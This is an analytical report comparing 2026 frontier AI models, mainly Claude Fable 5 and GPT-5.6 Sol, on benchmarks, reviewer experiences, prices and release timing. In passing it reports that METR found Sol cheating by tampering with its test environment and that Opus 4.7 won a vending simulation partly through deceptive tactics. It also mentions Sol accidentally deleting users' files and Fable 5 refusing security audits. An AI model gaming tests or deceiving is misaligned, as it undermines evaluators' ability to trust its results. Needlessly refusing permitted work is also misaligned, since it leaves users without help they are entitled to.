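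The human task times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the confidence intervals should be 14% wider to account for this. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between workers would more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. But such an error would affect all the models similarly, so it is more of a reason to doubt the number of hours than the ranking of the models.

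Equal ratios between horizons don't always mean equal improvements, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

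*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evaluation in November. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

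### How Epoch AI combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different problem, which is that testers don't run every model on the same tests. It compares models the way one might compare students who took different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which was harder, and a good grade on the harder exam then counts for more.

The ECI used 41 tests in June, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

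expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the published scores. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

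Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each test's influence depends on how well it separates the models, whereas Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index uses fixed weights.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which has some limits. Developers can choose which scores to publish, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, such as GDPval-AA. A single score can also hide differences between fields. For example, a model with an overall score of 155 could perform at the 160 level in mathematics.

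### Fable 5 and Sol on the index

In June, Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch index with 161, one point ahead of the older GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. No Anthropic model had led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 156 to 169, so a one-point lead was weak evidence that Fable 5 was the stronger model.

By 1 September, Epoch AI had a score for Sol, and the interval for Fable 5 was about half as wide.

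| Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 153.8 to 158.6 |

Fable 5's score rose by about 1.5 points between June and September, slightly more than its lead over Sol. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a score can change even if nobody has retested the model.

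The September intervals for Fable 5 and Sol mostly overlap. If the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 70% chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model on this scale. The probability may be somewhat higher because some of the uncertainty affects both scores in the same direction. This favors Fable 5, but not by enough to rank the two with confidence. Luna's interval lies entirely below theirs, so the index does separate it from the two flagships.

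Even if the 1.4-point gap is real, it's small. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap represents about five weeks of progress. On a test of suitable difficulty, it would mean a score difference of roughly three to seven percentage points, depending on how sharply the test separates models.

Anthropic also publishes a score for Mythos 5 on its own version of the index, which uses internal test results. The score is 161.3, close to Sol's 161.1, but Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

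The index casts doubt on Sol being only level with Opus 4.6, because Sol scores six points higher and their intervals don't overlap. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Sol's horizon should be about 2.3 times that of Opus 4.6, or around 28 hours. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. On that trend, the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February would imply about 25 hours by late June. Both calculations rely on the very uncertain figure for Opus 4.6, but their results fall within METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for Sol and well above the 16 hours at which METR's tests became unreliable.

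## Tests by companies and users with access to both

Most reviewers who used both models at length gave Fable 5 their largest and least defined jobs and used Sol for everyday work, though some preferred Sol overall. Nearly all of these reports rest on personal judgment. A few companies also scored the models on their own tasks. Fable 5 did better work in those tests, while Sol was usually faster.

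### Composio's 47 business-software tasks

Composio sells software that connects AI agents to applications such as Gmail, Jira and Salesforce. *OpenAI GPT 5.6 vs Claude Fable 5* (Dash, 2026), published two days after Sol's public launch, reports a Composio test on 47 tasks. In one type of task, the agent traces a checkout bug through three issue trackers, links each duplicate report once and leaves unrelated tickets alone. A grading program then runs a list of checks. The ten examples Dash published had 5 to 13 checks each, and missing any one meant failing the task.

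| | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 47 of 47 | 45 of 47 |
| Average tokens | 276,957 | 223,779 |
| Average tool calls | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Average time | 84.4 seconds | 79.6 seconds |

Both of Sol's failures were near misses. It found the right customer-support tickets but added some unrelated ones, and it counted 186 people with email addresses in an analytics database when there were 181. If the models were equally reliable and their results differed on exactly two tasks, Sol would fail both one time in four.

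The test is also too easy to show either model's limits. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026), published three days earlier, described 47 Composio tasks on 17 live business accounts. Fable 5 passed all of them, and GLM-5.2, a much cheaper open-weight model, passed 45. If these were the same tasks, as seems likely, Sol did no better than GLM-5.2. The average task in Dash's test took less than 90 seconds, although Dash presents it as a test of long-running tool use.

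Sol used 19% fewer tokens than Fable 5 over the whole test but 17% more on the ten tasks that Dash published as representative. On one Jira lookup, Sol made 18 tool calls to Fable 5's four and used almost three times as many tokens.

Composio has no obvious reason to favor either model. Its *Why Open-Weight Agents Need Better Tool Layers, Not Just Better Models* argues that the tools around a model matter too, and that argument is where its commercial interest lies.

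### What extra reasoning buys on DeepSWE

Dash recommends Sol at high effort as the default, largely because of its results on DeepSWE, Datacurve's test of long programming tasks. The table combines the figures Dash quotes with the results at max effort.

| Model and effort | Pass rate | Cost per task | Output tokens | Steps | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 61% | $1.86 | 18,000 | 31 | $3.05 |
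| Sol, high | 69% | $3.47 | 28,000 | 37 | $5.03 |
| Sol, xhigh | 71% | $4.70 | 41,000 | 44 | $6.62 |
| Sol, max | 73% | $8.39 | 60,000 | 61 | $11.49 |
| Fable 5, high | 69% | $9.18 | 57,000 | 59 | $13.30 |
| Fable 5, max | 70% | $21.63 | 119,000 | 88 | $30.90 |

At high effort the two models have the same pass rate, but Fable 5 costs 2.6 times as much. Moving Sol from medium to high raises its pass rate by eight points and its cost by $1.61 per task, or about $20 for each additional task solved. Moving to xhigh adds two points at about $62 per additional task, and moving to max adds two more at about $185. Fable 5 gains only one point between high and max, at over $1,200 per additional task solved.

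The later gains may not be real. Two points is about nine of the 452 attempts at each setting, which is within the margins of error at max effort.

DeepSWE's grading partly protects against the kind of cheating METR found in Sol. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, the grader extracts only the code changes the agent committed, then tests them in a fresh environment. An agent therefore gains nothing by tampering with the environment it worked in.

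### Superconductor's own tickets

Superconductor sells a tool that runs several coding agents on the same job. Its *GPT-5.6 lost our coding benchmark. We switched to it anyway* describes a test on the company's own Ruby on Rails production code. The team chose past changes that it considered good engineering, wrote a specification for each, and asked the agents to make the change without seeing the original solution.

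Fable 5 scored about 83%, Opus 4.8 about 80% and Sol at high effort about 77%. Sol sometimes wrote invalid code or solved the immediate problem in a way that would be hard to maintain. But it finished a ticket in five or six minutes, while the two Claude models took 23 to 25. The team made Sol its default because programmers could stay involved during a five-minute wait and kept running out of their Fable 5 allowance.

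Fable 5's six-point lead is about the same as its lead in the Rails developers' own test. Superconductor didn't publish the number of tickets or its scoring method, so it's hard to say how much of the gap could be luck.

### Reviewers who kept Fable 5 for the hardest jobs

On 8 July, the media and software company Every published one of the most detailed reviews, *Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026), which collected the opinions of nine staff members after they had used Sol for about a month. OpenAI gave Every early access but had no input on the review.

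Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, chose Sol first for almost every task and went back to Fable 5 for the hardest ones. Kieran Klaassen, an engineer, estimated that Sol could do about 90% of what Fable 5 could. Another engineer, Naveen Naidu, used Fable 5 to shape the plan and Sol to carry it out. Mike Taylor, who runs the company's technical consulting, preferred Sol in the Codex app when a person was supervising and Fable 5 when nobody was.

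In Every's main coding test, a model has to rewrite a messy codebase as a senior engineer would. Fable 5 scored 90 out of 100 and Sol scored 56. Sol understood the system but added about 12,900 lines of code, and Shipper traced nearly the whole gap to the parts of the rubric that reward simplicity. Parrott thinks the score understates Sol's ability because that one habit accounts for so much of the gap.

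Sol also came last of six models in Every's writing test, but most of the staff preferred it to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 for daily writing. The staff valued how quickly Sol revised a draft when told what was wrong, whereas the test measures what a model writes on its own.

The investor Matt Shumer, who usually prefers GPT models, was much more critical in *My GPT-5.6 Review* (Shumer, 2026). He describes getting access on 27 May and using Sol constantly for two weeks. In one run of several days, Sol built an explorable model of Manhattan with a working subway. Shumer stopped using Sol almost at once when Fable 5 came out. He reran some of his projects on Fable 5 and found its results on 3D graphics and video far better than Sol's, even after Sol had many attempts to improve.

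Shumer found a smaller difference in ordinary programming, where Fable 5 was slower and more expensive for the same job. He also kept Sol for security audits because Fable 5 can refuse them.

Simon Willison, who also had early access, wrote on his blog on launch day that Sol hadn't seemed better than Fable 5 at his complex coding tasks. Three days later, Willison (2026) called Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". These judgments are compatible if the two models are close in ability. Osmani's *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"* similarly describes Sol as not quite as sharp as Fable 5, but says its efficiency and availability might make it the better choice for everyday work.

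### Reviewers who preferred Sol

Claire Vo, who builds a product-management tool called ChatPRD, ranked Sol first in *My GPT-5.6 Sol Benchmark & 4 Game-Changing Workflows (vs. Fable)* (2026). She tested product documents, prototypes, debugging and conversational tone. Her own opinion made up 70% of the final score, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, supplied the other 30%. She acknowledges that the emphasis on prototypes shaped the ranking.

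Her best example is a debugging problem in ChatPRD, where several models couldn't complete a sequence of tool calls. Fable 5 repeatedly attributed the failure to those models. Sol reconsidered the software around them and soon got one, Sonnet 5, working.

Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the software company HashiCorp, also generally preferred Sol, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Hashimoto found Sol faster and just as good at planning. He used Fable 5 only for narrow debugging and performance work with a clear measure of success, which is almost the reverse of how Every divided the work.

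Jonathan Fulton, an engineer at Datadog, found it hard to choose between Sol and Fable 5. He paid for his own OpenAI subscription and gave Sol the same jobs he had given Fable 5 in June. The largest was translating about 100,000 lines of Python into Go. Tabbit's *Sol builds more complete apps, but the long migration is slower* (2026) reproduces his review of 16 July.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
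|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.5 hours | About 26 hours |
| Tests passed | 99.5% | 100% |
| Cost | About $1,000 | One weekly subscription limit and a reset |

Sol passed more than 20,000 tests. If Fable 5 faced the same number, its 99.5% pass rate means it failed about 100. Fulton ran each model only once, so the difference in accuracy could be chance, but the nearly fivefold difference in time is less likely to be. Fable 5 ran up to nine agents at once, while Fulton believed Sol was limited to four.

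### Why the reports conflict

The reviewers disagree most about design. Vo preferred Sol's interfaces, and Fulton found Sol's financial-planning app nicer to use than Fable 5's. Shumer thought Sol's designs were worse than even Opus 4.8's, and Shipper preferred Fable 5's version of a document editor. These preferences are largely matters of taste, and no reviewer reports hiding the models' names before judging the results.

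The tests also gave conflicting results on speed, though the size of the job may explain the difference. Sol was four or five times faster on Superconductor's tickets, which one agent can finish in minutes. Fulton's translation could be split into many parallel parts, which favors a system that runs more agents.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gathered dozens of users' reactions in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. The most common arrangement was to plan with Fable 5 and carry out the work with Sol, often with each model checking the other. Many users praised Sol's persistence, though David Manheim found it kept stopping and needed repeated prompting. Shumer and another user reported that Sol had accidentally deleted their files. Mowshowitz still considered Fable 5 the better model but thought Sol was better at web search and operating a computer.

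OpenAI decided who could try Sol before launch, and a company is unlikely to choose reviewers it expects to be hostile. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that many of the most enthusiastic early comments came from OpenAI employees. This selection should favor Sol, which makes it more significant that Shipper and Shumer still ranked Fable 5 higher on difficult tasks.

Each reviewer also picked the model that did best on the kind of work he or she cared about. Shumer's favorite test is a physics engine built from scratch, and Vo's is a working prototype. Most of them were comparing Codex with Claude Code as well as the models. Every's staff liked the Codex app itself, though one engineer found it hard to see what Sol had done.

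The reasoning settings used in the tests are also uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, Sol ran one reasoning level above its setting for the first few days after launch. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had experimented with reasoning effort in Codex and then reversed the change. Composio published its results during that period, so the tests it labeled "high" may have run closer to "xhigh".

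### Does the split have measured support?

The scores support dividing work between the models by how clearly a job is defined rather than by its size. In coding, Fable 5 leads on the short requests of CursorBench and FrontierCode but not on DeepSWE. In office work, Sol leads on the long projects of Agents' Last Exam, and Fable 5 leads on the contradictory files of AA-Briefcase. Every's rewriting test also fits this pattern, because the model had to decide what to leave out.

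Other results fit this pattern less well. The two models tied on Senior SWE-Bench, and Ehrenberg reports that Opus 5 beat both by eight points at investigating and fixing faults when scored only on whether the code worked. Sol did better than Fable 5 on Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending business. But the older Opus 4.7 beat both, partly through deceptive tactics, so the ranking is a poor guide to ability.

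There is less evidence that Sol does everyday work better. Fable 5 passed every one of Composio's short tasks and scored higher on Superconductor's tickets. Sol's measured advantages on routine work are speed and price, which matter more when both models can do the task. In June, Every's *Vibe Check* of Fable 5 found that its most skilled users considered the model a breakthrough for their hardest tasks, while less experienced users struggled to find a use for it.

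## Prices, access and new models after the launch

In the eight weeks after GPT-5.6's public launch, Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its more expensive subscriptions and released two newer models. OpenAI cut the prices of all three GPT-5.6 models and released a successor. Anthropic said its access decisions were due to a shortage of computing capacity, and OpenAI credited its first price cuts to greater efficiency. Commentators mostly attributed the companies' decisions to competition. The dates and prices suggest that the rivalry influenced pricing more than the timing of new models.

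### Fable 5 on subscription plans

At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its flat-rate monthly subscriptions until 22 June, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. After that, subscribers might have to buy usage credits, at the same per-token rates developers pay, until Anthropic had more capacity. The company wanted to gauge demand before committing to a low price for subscribers.

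The export order interrupted this trial after three days. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic set a new cutoff of 7 July, then moved it to 12 July and then 19 July. Subscribers could meanwhile use up to half their weekly allowance on the model. Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions "as soon as capacity allows", according to the website Noqta, but gave no date.

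Just before the last deadline, Anthropic decided that from 20 July its Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, and its premium Team seats would include Fable 5 for up to half of the weekly limit. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan and standard Team seats would need credits to use it, and received a one-time $100 credit.

Willison (2026) attributed the extension to 19 July to Sol being in the same class as Fable 5. He argued that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable 5 would stay available. On the same day, OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour usage limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. When Anthropic announced the final arrangement, Willison wrote that Sol, and perhaps the Chinese model Kimi K3, had made the plan to withdraw Fable 5 "untenable", because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. The Decoder's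 *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also cites competition as the likely reason.

This inference rests on timing, which only partly supports it. Anthropic must have moved the cutoff from 7 to 12 July by about 7 July, two days before Sol's public launch, although it already knew Sol was coming. It had also described the removal as temporary from the start, so keeping Fable 5 on some plans was a smaller reversal than it looked.

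The terms support Anthropic's explanation. A company worried only about losing customers to OpenAI would be unlikely to have excluded its $20 subscribers, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that this exclusion and the 50% cap still apply to later Fable models. Anthropic probably rationed Fable 5 because its capacity was limited, though competition helps explain why it let its highest-paying subscribers keep the model.

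The Decoder also reported that regular limits fell by 33% on 20 July, but this was only because a temporary increase ended. According to its notice of the promotion, Anthropic had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half on 13 May, almost a month before Fable 5 came out.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 15 days after Sol. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents it as a model for everyday use that comes close to Fable 5 at half the price. The table combines results from DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* with Sol's CursorBench scores and the late-July list prices.

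| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, late July | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| Cost per task on the index | $2.03 | $2.75 | $1.54 |
| CursorBench 3.2, max effort | 70.0% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| Cost per task on CursorBench | $8.23 | $17.32 | $5.69 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | – | 7.8% |
| Price per million tokens, input/output | $5/$25 | $10/$50 | $5/$30 |

Opus 5 made Fable 5's price hard to justify on CursorBench. Fable 5 costs $9.09 more per task than Opus 5 and scores half a percentage point higher. That works out to about $1,800 for each additional success, compared with about $90 when choosing Opus 5 over Sol.

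Sol's cost on the Intelligence Index rose from $1.04 at launch to $1.54. Its token prices hadn't changed, so Artificial Analysis had probably recalculated the figure. At the new figure, Sol costs 56% as much as Fable 5, closer to OpenAI's original claim of "roughly half" than to Artificial Analysis's "a third".

The largest difference was on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently it learns the rules. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol, and its run cost $20,700, compared with $25,100 for Sol's. Fable 5 still had no published result in early September, so it can't be compared with Sol on this test.

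Opus 5 also addressed several complaints about Fable 5. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and questions about biology and chemistry no longer triggered a fallback. Pro subscribers could use Opus 5 without buying credits. Fable 5 remained better at recalling facts, and Opus 5 was more likely to make up answers.

These were complaints about Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic had reason to release Opus 5 whatever OpenAI did. Anthropic also can't have trained the model in response to a launch 15 days earlier. Sol might have influenced the release date, but not the price, which was the same as Opus 4.8's.

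### OpenAI's price cuts

On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, leaving Sol's unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains. Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and had run experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

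Gains of that size could cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI must have found other savings on Luna or accepted a smaller margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to customers' growing interest in price and to pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

After the price cut, OpenAI again compared Luna with Fable 5, claiming that Luna scored higher on Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost nearly 99% lower. The cost figure is right, since an 80% cut reduces the cost of Luna's run on the public tasks from $235 to $47, about 1% of Fable 5's $4,340. But Luna led by less than one point on the later leaderboard.

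On 6 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of Sol and Luna. According to OpenAI, the new Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, stayed on the July versions, so the update didn't make the summer's coding comparisons out of date.

OpenAI cut Sol's price on 21 August. Its developer reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists the new prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI called the price promotional and guaranteed it until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

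| Model | Price at launch, input/output | Price from 21 August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $4/$20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15 | $2/$12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | $0.20/$1.20 |

After the cut, Fable 5's input, output and cached tokens each cost exactly 2.5 times as much as Sol's. At the new prices, a Sol trial in JuliaHub's test would have cost between $1.16 and $1.39 instead of $1.74, making Fable 5 about seven to eight times as expensive rather than 5.5 times.

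Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the price cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers, an explanation it did not attribute to OpenAI. The new prices support this account. For the four weeks after Opus 5 appeared, Sol's output tokens cost more than Opus 5's, even though Opus 5 ranked higher. The cut put Sol exactly 20% below Opus 5 on both input and output. OpenAI may have chosen the prices because they were round numbers, but Opus 5 had given it a clear reason to reduce the output price more than the input price.

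### Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It scored 66 on the Intelligence Index that day, ahead of Opus 5 (63), Fable 5 (62) and Sol (61). Anthropic kept the basic price the same but cut the charge for reusing stored text by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the launch as a sign that developers now also have to address customers' concerns, and long-running agents benefit most from the lower charge for stored text.

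Fable 5.1 at max effort still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, at $3.76 in Artificial Analysis's tests, because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. At xhigh, the next setting down, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, a higher score and a lower cost than Fable 5 at max.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had meant to launch earlier, but a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, delayed the release. The timing may therefore not have been a direct reply to Anthropic.

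Astra's price is better evidence of rivalry. OpenAI charged $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5 and 5.1. Willison called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". OpenAI also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 41 days after Opus 5 had taken a large lead with 30.2%.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put both models at 53 on a newer, harder version of its index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. In July, much of Sol's cost advantage over Fable 5 had come from cheaper tokens. Astra's tokens were not cheaper, and its stored text cost four times as much to reuse, but it used only 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1.

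Other comparisons gave mixed results. The French business site JDN's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed nine benchmarks, with Astra ahead on five and Fable 5.1 on four. On Epoch AI's index, Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. Lee also calculated scores by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Fable 5.1 led by three points in software engineering.

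### How long each lead lasted

The scores published at each launch come from different versions of the Intelligence Index, but version 4.3, from September, covers all five models. In that version, Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 each, Opus 5 51, Fable 5 50 and Sol 47. Combining these scores with the release dates shows how long each lead lasted.

| Leading model | From | Until | Length |
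|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 24 July | 45 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 1 September | 39 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 3 September | 2 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | 3 September | 27 October at the latest | Up to 54 days |

Because of the export order, customers could use Fable 5 for only about 26 of its 45 days. Opus 5 led Fable 5 by one point, a gap small enough to be measurement error. The two-day lead also depends on the version of the index, since Artificial Analysis (2026) still had Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on version 4.2, published on 4 September. Astra drew level only when Artificial Analysis added harder command-line tasks and a test of business workflows a few days later.

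Sol never led on this measure. Anthropic held first place for 86 days, from 9 June to 3 September, with two models. Sol trailed Fable 5 by one point in July and by three on version 4.3, which includes AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5 had clearly beaten Sol.

By 27 October, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led version 5 of the index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic charged $4 for input and $20 for output for it, a fifth less than for Opus 5 and the same prices OpenAI was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the second exact match in two months, though neither company is known to have said it was matching the other's prices.

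Opus 5.5 had lost first place by 17 November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra and cost 20% less per token, at $8 and $40. OpenAI also cut the price of reusing stored text from $1 to $0.40, after a similar move by Anthropic in September. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task.

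The order was different on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they found it weak at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". By then, Anthropic had moved the original Fable 5 to its list of legacy models, still priced at $10 and $50, and promised not to retire it before 9 June 2027.
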